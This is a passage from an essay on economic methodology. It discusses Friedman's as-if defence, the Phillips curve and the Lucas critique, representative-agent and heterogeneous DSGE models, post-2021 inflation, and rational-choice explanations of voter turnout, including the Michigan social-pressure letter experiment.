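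One of these elements is the price. In a perfectly competitive market, each person is too small to affect the price and decides only how much to buy or sell at it. Suppose that 1,000 people trade eggs, the price is £2 a dozen, and buyers want more eggs than sellers offer. Everyone takes the £2 as given, so nobody in the theory can raise it. The price depends on what all the traders want together, but none of them chooses it. Economists have traditionally explained how the price changes by imagining an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply equals demand and only then lets people trade.

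A double auction needs no central figure to set prices, because every price is one trader's offer that another has accepted. An individualist can therefore trace each price to two people's actions. But the auction's rules determine which offers count, and Arrow argued more generally that "individual behavior is always mediated by social relations".

### Budgets, rules and reasons

These results are some of the best support for Friedman's argument that a false assumption can lead to true predictions. Becker's shoppers don't maximise their utility, but a theory that assumes they do, and that they prefer to spend half their budget on tea, correctly predicts that they will buy less tea when its price rises. Traders in a double auction don't calculate the market's equilibrium, yet their prices approach it.

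But the opposite assumption often succeeds as well. In a passage quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, Becker wrote that households behave "as if" they were rational and also "as if" they were irrational, and that the main evidence for the first claim supports the second equally well. A falling demand curve therefore gives economists no reason to assume that shoppers choose rationally rather than at random. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) objects that Becker still wanted to keep the assumption of rationality, and that it is strange to keep an assumption because it makes no difference.

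Friedman could rightly answer that rationality makes a difference elsewhere. Suppose that someone who used to buy five packets of each drink gets a budget of £30 when tea goes up to £4. A rational shopper will not now buy more than five packets of tea, because the shopper could have bought that combination of drinks for less than £20 at the old prices and chose something else. A third of random shoppers with the same budget will buy more than five. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as the alternative to rational choice in this way. Real traders also behave more like maximisers than like random bidders when the supply curve is flat. Economists can learn whether people are rational only from cases like these, where the two assumptions lead to different predictions.

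Methodological individualists face a different problem, because Becker explained a social outcome without referring to anyone's beliefs or aims. His shoppers have no reasons of the kind Weber sought to understand. They buy less tea because their money runs out, and *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* classifies this as a fact about institutions. A budget depends on property, wages and shopkeepers who insist on payment.

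An individualist can reply that institutions work only through what people do. Gode and Sunder wrote that "rules are meaningful only if individuals follow them", and an individualist can reasonably ask why a shopkeeper demands payment or a trader honours a bid. If rules and budgets count as relations between individuals, the broad version of methodological individualism can include them. The narrow version, which allows only individuals and their properties, can't explain why prices became more stable when Smith replaced Chamberlin's haggling with a public auction. Smith's traders were much like Chamberlin's and had the same reasons to buy cheap and sell dear, so the greater stability came from the change in rules.

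## Inflation and unemployment: predictions that fail when policy changes

Smith could change the rules of a market and watch what his traders did, but a government considering a new policy has to predict what people will do, usually from data collected under the old one. In the 1970s, a relation between inflation and unemployment that economists had trusted for more than a decade broke down. Friedman had already given a reason to expect this, based on what workers and employers believe.

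### A menu for governments

In 1958 the economist William Phillips published a study of nearly a century of British wages and unemployment. Wages had risen quickly when few people were out of work and slowly, if at all, when many were. This makes sense if employers short of staff have to outbid one another. They may then raise prices to cover the higher wages, so economists use the name Phillips curve for the relation between unemployment and price inflation as well as the one between unemployment and wage growth.

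Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew an American version in 1960 and called it a menu. They guessed that stable prices would cost the country 5 to 6 per cent unemployment, and that 3 per cent unemployment would mean inflation of 4 to 5 per cent a year. The correlation held for the rest of the decade. According to Essential Scholars (2022), most economists concluded that a government could have less unemployment if it accepted slightly more inflation.

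| Year | US unemployment | US inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The first three rows look like choices from a menu. The last two have higher inflation and higher unemployment than any combination on Samuelson and Solow's menu. Samuelson and Solow had warned that the menu might change over time, but *Misconceptions about Milton Friedman's 1968 Presidential Address* (Conversable Economist, 2018) calls it a fallacy to say that they had already made Friedman's argument.

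### What workers expect

Friedman (1968) said in *The Role of Monetary Policy* that Phillips's analysis had a "basic defect" because it did not distinguish money wages from what those wages would buy. Edmund Phelps made a similar argument at about the same time.

Suppose prices have been stable for years, and the central bank then creates money faster. Spending rises, and a firm finds that it can charge 4 per cent more. It offers new staff £515 a week instead of £500. This wage has risen less than the firm's prices, so the firm wants more workers. An unemployed person thinks £515 is a good offer and takes it, but only because they have not yet noticed that it now buys what £495 used to.

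Once workers notice that prices have risen, they ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to what Friedman called its "natural rate". He thought minimum wages and unions raised this rate and better information about vacancies would lower it, so by "natural" he didn't mean fixed or desirable.

To put numbers on this, suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent and

unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation),

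with everything in percentages. People start by expecting stable prices, and afterwards they expect whatever inflation was in the previous period. The government can hold inflation at 4 per cent or hold unemployment at 3 per cent.

| Period | Expected inflation if actual inflation stays at 4% | Unemployment | Expected inflation if unemployment stays at 3% | Inflation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
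| 1 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 12% | 16% |

In the first period, the government gets the result the Phillips curve predicted. After that, it can keep unemployment at 3 per cent only by surprising people again with even higher inflation. If it gives up after period 4 and brings inflation down to 12 per cent, people will still expect 16, and unemployment will rise to 7 per cent. Friedman thought something like this had happened in Brazil. When the government there cut inflation from over 75 per cent to about 45, wages rose faster than prices and unemployment rose sharply.

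Friedman admitted that he had no systematic evidence on the timing. He guessed that in the United States the first effects would last two to five years and full adjustment would take a couple of decades.

The 1970s are good evidence for Friedman, though less clear than the table of American figures suggests. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment whatever people expected. Historians also disagree about how much Friedman cared about the Phillips curve. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, calls Friedman's view of the curve the most durable contribution of his presidential address. James Forder, in *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address to the American Economic Association?* (2017), argues that Friedman's real aim was to persuade central banks to follow fixed rules.

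Friedman's address fits a little awkwardly with his 1953 essay. The Phillips curve had been predicting well, but he rejected it because it assumed that workers never learn that prices are rising. He could fairly reply that he was offering a rival hypothesis with a different prediction, and that he already had some evidence for it, from Brazil and from economists who got a better fit when they allowed for price changes. But he arrived at that hypothesis by asking what people in the labour market would believe.

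### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas turned this into a general argument in 1976. The large forecasting models of the time had the form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ),

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is government policy, *ε* is chance and *θ* is a list of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, economists put each into the model as *x* and left *θ* alone. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that *F* and *θ* summarise the rules by which people decide what to buy, make and save. Those rules depend on what people expect, which depends on how the government behaves. So a relation estimated under one policy need not hold under another.

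One of his examples is a model of sellers who see the price of their own product at once but learn about prices in general only later. When their price rises more than they expected, they can't tell whether demand for their product has gone up or everything is getting dearer, so they produce somewhat more. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 per cent, and each point above that raises output by half a per cent. An economist who plots the figures will find that

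output above normal = ½ × inflation − 1.

This relation could hold for decades, but it would change if the government aimed for 6 per cent inflation, because sellers would come to expect that rate. The last number in the equation would go from 1 to 3, and output would return to normal, although the original equation seems to imply that it would stay 2 per cent above normal.

The ½ can change too. If prices in general hardly ever move unexpectedly, a seller will take most of a surprising price rise as good news about the product. In Lucas's model, the share that sellers treat as news of this kind is

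variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level).

If these variances are 4 and 1, the share is four fifths. If erratic policy raises the second variance to 16, the share falls to one fifth, and the same surprise has a quarter of its earlier effect on output.

The same problem arises with the tax credits that governments sometimes offer firms for buying machinery during a slump. Economists had estimated the effect of these credits as if firms thought each one was permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if firms know the credit is usually unavailable for about five years and then available for one, its effect could be about 4.5 times the estimate.

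Lucas accepted that the models forecast well. He pointed out that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors. This is a sensible way to forecast the next few quarters, even if the parameters *θ* are drifting, but it gives no reason to trust the models' predictions about an untried policy. Hausman's used-car buyer has the same problem if the test drive was on a different kind of road from the ones the buyer will use.

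The critique is one of the best practical arguments for methodological individualism. An economist who knows why sellers produce more when prices rise can work out what they will do under a new policy, which the correlation between prices and output alone doesn't reveal. The critique also shows why Friedman's test needs care, since a theory that has predicted well under one policy may fail under another.

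It doesn't follow that every theory of the economy has to start from individuals. Hoover (2001), in *Does Macroeconomics Need Microfoundations?*, notes that nobody can trace the decisions of millions of people and add them up. He thinks economists accepted the demand for microfoundations because they were sure that only individuals exist, a view called ontological individualism. Individuals also use economy-wide quantities to make decisions. To decide how much to save for his daughters' education, Hoover has to guess future inflation and interest rates, which he does with crude rules, such as assuming that interest rates will equal their past average. A theory of his saving therefore has to mention inflation.

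### One household for a whole country

Economists responded to Lucas by building models in which people plan ahead and know how policy works. The usual kind is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. In the standard version, a single household chooses how much to spend and work in every future quarter to get the greatest expected utility from its lifetime income. Firms maximise profit but can't change their prices whenever they like. The central bank sets interest rates by a rule, and random shocks disrupt everyone's plans. As Lucas wanted, the household and firms make new plans if the central bank adopts a different rule.

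Central banks do use these models. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2023) describe the one the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago uses for forecasting and policy analysis. In *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE Models*, Guerrón-Quintana and Nason (2025) report that universities and policymakers are still interested in such models.

The household is a representative agent, and Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, thought such agents deserved "a decent burial". The aggregation theorem already implies that a population of rational people need not behave like one rational person. Kirman added that even if it does, a new policy may affect people differently, and a different agent may be needed to represent them afterwards. The representative can even prefer the first of two situations when everyone it represents prefers the second, a result for which Kirman credits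 the first numerical example to Michael Jerison.

In a simple case of this kind, Mary and Tom always have equal incomes. Mary buys 20 packets of tea a month when the price is £1 a packet, and four fewer for each extra pound on the price, whatever her income. Tom always buys one packet for every £3 he spends on other things. They each have £40 and tea costs £1 a packet, so Tom buys 10 packets. Then the price of tea rises to £6.

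Mary gives up tea. At prices between the old and the new, she would have bought 10 packets on average, so the rise of £5 a packet is as bad for her as losing £50, and she would need an income of £90 to be as well off as before. Tom also needs £90, to buy his 10 packets for £60 and £30 of other things. If they each get £91, both prefer the new situation.

An economist who sees only Mary and Tom's total purchases can describe them perfectly as the choices of one rational person. To find out how much money this representative person would need to be as well off as before, the economist adds up, for each penny rise in the price of tea, the extra cost of all the tea the pair would buy. The total comes to £184. Mary and Tom have only £182 between them, so the representative person prefers the old situation.

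The mistake comes from splitting the money equally. Mary drinks more tea than Tom at first, so half the compensation is more than Tom needs early in the rise. He spends some of the excess on tea, which Mary would not have done. The pair therefore buy more tea than they would if each had got exactly enough, and the economist concludes that the next penny hurts them more than it does.

The gap in this example is small, and Mary and Tom have odd tastes. Still, economists who use a representative agent to judge which policy makes people better off assume there is no such gap, and they can't check that assumption from total purchases.

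Hoover objects to presenting representative-agent models as microeconomics. No real person maximises utility with a country's whole income as the budget, so he calls these models "the simulacrum of microeconomics, not the genuine article". Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by what huge numbers of molecules do together, and he says that using a representative-agent model is like treating the gas as one big molecule.

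The model is usually defended as an approximation that still constrains the economist. The household that spends more when interest rates fall is the same one that decides how much to work, so an economist can't invent a convenient motive for each equation. The economist V. V. Chari told Congress in 2010 that anyone with a coherent story about the economy could tell it in a DSGE model. Hoover accepts that the representative agent could be a useful idealisation, but then it has to be justified by how well it works. Its users can no longer dismiss other models for lacking microfoundations, because their own models lack them too.

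### Do the new models hold up better?

If the remedy works, the parameters of a DSGE model should stay the same when policy changes. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested this in *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003). They found that some models with forward-looking people were less stable than a model that predicted inflation and output from their past values. The model based on past values also fitted the data better.

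A paper they published in 2002 helps to explain why. In many forward-looking models,

inflation now = inflation expected next quarter + *γ* × (output above normal),

where *γ* is positive. Rearranging this shows that when output is above normal, people must expect inflation to fall. In practice inflation has tended to rise after booms. Modellers can repair this by letting some firms raise prices in line with past inflation, but they add that habit mainly because the data call for it.

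The results don't refute Lucas, but they show that writing down a household's plans doesn't guarantee that an economist has found what stays constant when policy changes. The simple model's stability may also be less impressive than it looks. Jesper Lindé (2001) simulated economies in which the critique was true and important, and found that a standard statistical test often failed to detect it with as much data as economists usually have.

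McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, tested the best-known DSGE model, which Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007. The model uses seven data series, including output, wages, inflation and hours worked. McDonald and Shalizi estimated it on 200 quarters of American data and used it to forecast the next 51. They then repeated this with the series labelled in each of the 5,039 possible wrong orders, so that the model might receive wages as output and inflation as consumption. If the model captures how an economy works, swapping the labels should make its forecasts much worse. But about 38 per cent of the wrong orders gave better forecasts than the correct order on one measure, and 51 per cent did on another, though none fitted the first 200 quarters better.

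These figures are unreliable because the economist Joshua Brault found two errors in the code (himaginary, 2022). One made the shocks in simulated data far too small, which spoils a separate test in the paper of whether estimation could recover the model's parameters from centuries of artificial data. The other gave the same value to two unrelated parameters, firms' fixed costs and the central bank's response to inflation, and could have affected the swaps as well. Shalizi (2022), in *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks*, accepted that bugs had affected all the numbers. He still expected the pattern to survive because an older model had behaved similarly with standard software, but as of July 2026 his post included no corrected results. A contributor to a Dynare forum discussion also distrusted the paper because other economists had run similar simulations without trouble.

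The swapping test is a good idea, and someone should run it with working code. Even then, poor forecasts would be hard to interpret. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found in 2010 that DSGE models forecast badly, but suggested that this was partly because central banks were keeping inflation stable. If a bank offsets every rise in inflation it foresees, only the unforeseeable rises remain, and even a true model would forecast no better than guessing 2 per cent every year.

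### Many households

Economists can also replace the single household with many different ones. This matters because a household that has savings and plans far ahead will spend little of an unexpected £100, while one that has run out of money may spend nearly all of it. In *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (2018), Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante built a model with both kinds of household. In representative-agent models, a cut in interest rates works almost entirely by persuading the household to spend now rather than later. In their model, it works mostly by creating jobs and raising incomes, which people then spend. A central banker would therefore reach quite different conclusions from the two kinds of model about whom a rate cut will help and how quickly.

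The more realistic model doesn't necessarily forecast better. *Estimating HANK for Central Banks* (2023), by Sushant Acharya and colleagues, compared a prominent many-household model with Smets and Wouters's model. The many-household model was notably worse at forecasting output and other measures of real activity. It did badly even on consumption, where including different kinds of households ought to help most.

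Friedman could have used this result in 1953, but it is relevant to only one of Kirman's objections. A model with a representative agent can forecast total spending well and still mislead a government about who gains from a policy, as it would with Mary and Tom. *The St. Louis Fed DSGE Model* (2024), which the bank revised in September 2025, is a compromise with two kinds of household, workers and capitalists. Its builders recommend it for studying taxes and public spending.

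### Inflation after 2021

In December 2021 the median policymaker at the Federal Reserve expected American prices to rise by 2.6 per cent in 2022. They rose by nearly 6 per cent. The Fed's economists had both old-style and DSGE models to draw on, so the forecast was not a success for either kind.

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon had already argued that DSGE models fail in crises because the pattern of shocks changes. The blog longandvariable replied that some versions let their parameters change over time. That may well improve the forecasts, but forecasters in the 1970s also let their parameters drift, and Lucas argued that this doesn't help anyone judge a new policy unless the model explains why they drift. The St. Louis model's builders had to decide how to allow for the pandemic before they could estimate the model on recent data.

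One of the most influential explanations of the surge came from a simpler model. In *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2025), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard used a few equations for wages, prices and expectations, estimated from past data. They attributed most of the early rise to energy prices, food prices and shortages of goods such as cars. They found that the shortage of workers mattered little at first, but expected its effects to last longer.

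The fall in inflation was as surprising as the rise. In June 2022, when annual consumer price inflation was 9.1 per cent, the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers said that containing it would take about five years of unemployment above 5 per cent. A year later inflation was 3 per cent, and unemployment was still 3.6 per cent.

Friedman's argument can account for this if people had never come to expect high inflation, because their expectations then did not have to fall. Bernanke and Blanchard's can too, since energy prices fell and the shortages ended. To find out how much each factor contributed, economists need to know what people expected in 2022, for which they rely mostly on surveys. In the University of Michigan's survey, households continued to expect inflation of about 3 per cent a year over the long run. Friedman's theory of inflation is hard to test without such surveys,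 although he had little faith in them as tests of a theory.

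## Why people vote

Officials counted about 131 million American voters in the 2008 presidential election. The theory of choice that economists apply to shoppers and firms seems to imply that nearly all of these voters should have stayed at home.

The economist Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a flood wall would cost £1 million and save each of 10,000 households £500. A household that contributes £100 pays for a ten-thousandth of the wall and saves about 5p from that share. If the others pay, it will be protected anyway. Every household therefore has a reason to let its neighbours pay, and the wall may never be built, although it would save the households five times what it costs. Olson concluded that large groups seldom act on a shared interest unless someone compels the members or rewards them separately for taking part.

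### A vote worth a fraction of a cent

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, Anthony Downs (1957) had already applied similar reasoning to elections. He treated voting purely as a way to choose a government. If a man prefers party A but votes for party B to avoid a tantrum from his wife, his vote may be sensible for his home life, but Downs counts it as irrational. He left out other motives because, if any motive counted, everything anyone does would be rational by definition.

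The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook (1968) gave the usual formula in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*. A citizen votes if

*pB* + *D* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is how much the citizen would gain if the better candidate won, and *C* is the cost of voting in time and trouble. *D* is whatever the citizen gets from voting regardless of the result, such as the satisfaction of having done a duty. Without *D*, this is Downs's basic calculation.

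Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated *p* from state polls a week before the 2008 election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be needed for victory by the chance that its vote would then be tied. The national average was about 1 in 60 million, so a vote was worth less than two hundredths of a cent to someone who stood to gain $10,000 if their candidate won. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million, which made a vote there worth a tenth of a cent to the same person.

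The theory predicts very low turnout rather than none, because if everyone else stayed at home, a single vote would decide the election. Suppose everyone stands to gain $10,000 and voting costs each of them $5 worth of time. Voting is then worthwhile if *p* is at least 1 in 2,000. If *p* is inversely proportional to the number of voters, it reaches that level when a little over 4,000 people vote in the whole country. The actual number was about 30,000 times as large.

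The same reasoning is much better at predicting how little voters know. Downs, quoted by DBx (2017) on the blog Cafe Hayek, argued that a voter who studies the issues has no perceptible effect on how well the country is governed, and so has a reason not to study them. Grofman (2004), in *Reflections on Public Choice*, thinks it is hard to overestimate voters' ignorance, especially about facts, though he adds that some people follow campaigns as keenly as others follow sport.

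### A sense of duty

If a person's sense of duty to vote (*D*) is larger than the trouble of voting (*C*), they will vote even when their chance of deciding the election (*p*) is zero. Critics object that this lets the theory fit any choice. If Anna votes, her sense of duty must have outweighed the trouble, and if she stays at home, the trouble must have been at least as great. Riker and Ordeshook themselves inferred that voting is reasonable for those who vote and not voting is equally reasonable for those who don't.

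Ordeshook (2006) later wrote that he and Riker had originally wanted to show that people respond to how competitive an election is, not to explain why anyone votes. He admitted that their data were weak. Critics had called it a tautology to explain voting by a private benefit such as a feeling of duty. He replied that nobody makes that objection when told that people go to restaurants because they are hungry.

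The comparison with hunger is less helpful than it looks, because we can check whether someone is hungry without waiting to see if they enter a restaurant. Someone who has just eaten a large lunch, for example, probably won't go to one. Duty can explain voting in the same way only if researchers can measure it, or change it, separately from turnout.

Grofman offers a different defence. He thinks economists should use Downs's model to predict changes in turnout rather than its level. Few people choose their food only to live longer, but some will stop eating a food if they learn it is dangerous. Similarly, people who vote mainly from duty may still be more likely to vote when the election matters more or voting takes less effort.

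Evidence on how the effort of voting affects turnout fits this, though the effects are small. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, cite research suggesting that reforms such as postal voting or election-day registration raise turnout by at most about three percentage points.

Turnout also tends to be higher in close elections, as the model predicts, but the model explains this poorly. In 2008, moving from an average state to one of the four where a vote was most likely to matter would have raised the value of a vote by less than a tenth of a cent. It is hard to believe that so small a difference persuaded anyone to vote. People may greatly overestimate their chance of deciding the result, or the parties may simply campaign harder where the race is close. An economist who wants to predict turnout in a close race with hardly any campaigning would need to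 know which explanation is right.

### Counting everyone else

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, still explained voting by *pB* but let *B* include benefits to other people. Suppose a voter believes that the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off, or $30 billion in all. If the voter cares about a stranger's dollar a hundredth as much as their own, this is worth $300 million to them. A 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $5, just enough to pay for the trip to the polling station.

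The size of the country makes little difference to the value of a vote. Science News' *Counting how votes count* explains that the argument works if the total payoff grows at least as fast as the chance of deciding the election shrinks. With ten times as many people, the chance would be about a tenth as large, but ten times as many would benefit, so the vote would still be worth $5. Turnout also tends to stabilise itself. If half the voters stopped voting, each remaining vote would be worth about $10, and some of those who had stopped would have a reason to vote again.

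This is the best repair of Downs's calculation because it can explain high turnout without *D*, and Edlin and colleagues link it to surveys suggesting that people choose candidates for the good of society. It also gives the chance of deciding the election a believable effect on the value of a vote, which would be $30 in New Mexico or Virginia.

But it then predicts too large a difference in turnout between states. Before the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) listed Maryland among the states where a voter had no realistic chance of affecting the electoral college. Maryland was just as safe in 2008, yet about two thirds of eligible people voted there, much the same as in neighbouring Virginia. Gelman points out that a vote in a safe state might still change who wins the national popular vote, or turn a rounded 50–50 result into 51–49, and so affect how much authority the winner has. These effects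 may matter, but surely less than who becomes president, so Virginians should still have had a much stronger reason to vote.

### Letters about the neighbours

Gerber and colleagues found a way to change *D* without changing the rest of the formula. They divided *D* into the satisfaction of doing one's duty and the pride or shame one feels when others find out whether one voted. In Michigan, as in other American states, the ballot is secret, but whether someone voted is on public record.

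Eleven days before Michigan's primary election in August 2006, researchers sent one of four letters to each of about 80,000 randomly chosen households and no letter to another 100,000. Every letter urged people to vote as a civic duty, and three of them also told people that their voting was being monitored in some way.

| What the household received | Turnout | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
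| No letter | 29.7% | |
| An appeal to civic duty | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| The appeal, and notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| The appeal, and a list showing which members of the household had voted before | 34.5% | 4.8 |
| The appeal, and a list that included the neighbours | 37.8% | 8.1 |

The last two letters also promised an updated list after the election. A letter about the neighbours cost 30 cents to print and send. That worked out to $1.93 per extra vote, compared with about $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign.

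Turnout rose, though it could easily have fallen. People sometimes do the opposite of what a heavy-handed message demands, and many who received the list of neighbours phoned the researchers to ask to be left off future lists. The increases among frequent and occasional voters were about what one would expect if the pressure had pushed both groups equally. The election was a low-profile primary, and every household had at least one member who had voted in 2004. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that the pressure had less effect in the 2008 presidential election.

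The letters did not raise anyone's chance of deciding the election or bring the polling station any nearer. So the experiment gives *D* some of the independent support that hunger has, and it supplies the kind of mechanism Elster wanted. It doesn't show how much ordinary turnout depends on other people's opinions, because nearly 30 per cent voted without a letter. Duty may still be a strong motive despite the small effect of the plain appeal, since people who feel it strongly may not need reminding.

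Downs had deliberately excluded motives like these. The letter about the household worked partly by letting husbands and wives see each other's voting record, which is close to his example of the man who votes to keep the peace at home. Social pressure may also explain why so many people vote while knowing so little about the candidates, since neighbours can find out whether someone voted but not whether they read about the candidates first.

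The norm of voting is a social fact in Durkheim's sense. The letters show that it moves people to vote partly because they care what their neighbours think of them.

### Green and Shapiro's complaint

Donald Green, one of the researchers behind the Michigan experiment, had earlier co-written the best-known attack on theories like Downs's. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), he and Ian Shapiro argued that political scientists who assume rational actors had produced a great deal of theory but very few successful applications. The economist Herbert Gintis calls turnout the centrepiece of their critique, and credits the political scientist Morris Fiorina with calling turnout "the paradox that ate rational choice theory".

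*How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory* (Johnson, 1996) sets out Green and Shapiro's main charges against rational choice theorists. They argue that when a prediction fails, theorists give the actors new goals, information or attitudes to risk until the theory fits, and that if this doesn't work, theorists say the theory was never meant for such cases. Green and Shapiro could not see what behaviour every version of the theory would fail to explain. They wanted researchers to state in advance which rival explanation they were testing the theory against and what result would count as failure.

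Johnson agreed that testing had lagged behind theory, but thought the critics had misunderstood what was being tested. Rationality in the thin sense means only that people pursue their goals consistently and efficiently. To explain anything, a theorist must also specify those goals. If the explanation fails, the theorist has probably specified the wrong goals and should try others rather than give up the idea that people have reasons for what they do.

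This is a fair account of how research proceeds, but it doesn't justify every revision. A new version deserves credit if it predicts something besides the failure that prompted it. Adding *D* without measuring it produced no such prediction. Counting benefits to others did, although the prediction about safe states looks wrong. Dividing *D* into private satisfaction and public reputation also produced a new prediction, which the results of the Michigan letters supported.

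Susanne Lohmann, another defender of the theory, accused Green and Shapiro of treating many collective problems as prisoner's dilemmas, in which a selfish person does better by not cooperating whatever anyone else does. Voting doesn't fit this description, because even a selfish citizen should vote if hardly anyone else will. But correcting the mistake raises predicted turnout only from zero to a few thousand people. John Ferejohn and Satz defended the search for a single theory of action, though they allowed that such a theory might hold only for some kinds of choice.

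Johnson's main reply was that theories can be judged only against other theories, and that Green and Shapiro had not offered one. Grofman writes more bluntly that "you can't beat something with nothing."

### Would Friedman have kept the theory?

Two of Friedman's statements seem to conflict on whether economists should reject Downs's hypothesis that voters are self-interested. He wrote that they should reject a hypothesis if experience contradicts its predictions either frequently or more often than those of an alternative, and Downs's hypothesis predicts wrongly at every national election. But he also wrote that criticism of unrealistic assumptions is largely beside the point unless a different hypothesis predicts better "for as wide a range of phenomena". No theory of civic duty also covers the price of chairs and the effect of a tax on cigarettes, as the assumption of self-interest does.

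The second statement is a weaker defence of the theory than its supporters need, because it concerns critics who object only to assumptions, and the objection here is to a wrong prediction. Friedman also judged a hypothesis by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain. If these include the level of turnout, even the crude rule that turnout will be about the same as last time predicts it better than Downs's calculation, usually by tens of percentage points. It doesn't matter for Friedman's test that the rule offers no explanation of turnout.

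Friedman could still have kept the self-interested model for other purposes, as he did with perfect competition in the cigarette industry. An economist might use it to predict that postal voting will raise turnout slightly, or that voters won't read manifestos. Adding an unmeasured term *D* is harder to defend by his standards, because he wanted predictions that were not true by definition. He objected to full-cost pricing on the same grounds.

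Better rival models may also be emerging. The review article *Rational Theories of Voter Turnout* concludes that models do better when they depart from Downs's assumptions about behaviour, especially by including social groups and learning. Political scientists found these alternatives by asking what voters are like, the sort of inquiry that Friedman thought could suggest hypotheses but not test them.

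### No one goes bankrupt by voting

Friedman argued that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profit, but no similar process removes people who vote when it isn't worth their time. Someone who wastes half an hour at a polling station every few years loses only that time and can vote again at the next election.

According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), Satz and Ferejohn argued that a theory of rational choice sometimes explains behaviour through the constraints on a social position, without describing anyone's psychology. By this reasoning, the theory should work better for parties than for voters, because a party that ignores what wins elections will lose office.

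The evidence for this is mixed. Grofman reports that two competing parties do not end up close together, although each should gain by moving towards the middle if voters are spread out from left to right and choose the nearer party. When an American congressional seat passes from one party to the other, the new member often votes very differently from the old one. Riker predicted that parties would form coalitions no larger than they needed to win, so as to share power with as few others as possible. Only about 40 per cent of European cabinets after the Second World War fitted this prediction, though that is far more than chance would produce. Politicians also care about policy, and the risk of losing an election evidently constrains them less than the risk of bankruptcy constrains firms.

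Ordinary voters do face one kind of discipline, but it works against Downs's prediction. Until fairly recently, Italian officials posted non-voters' names outside the town hall and stamped "Did not vote" on their certificates of good conduct. This penalised the people who behaved as the self-interested model predicts. Gerber and colleagues suggest that a decline in this kind of pressure may help explain why American turnout fell sharply after the 1880s, when the secret ballot arrived, party officials had to keep away from the polls, and more people lived among neighbours who didn't know them.
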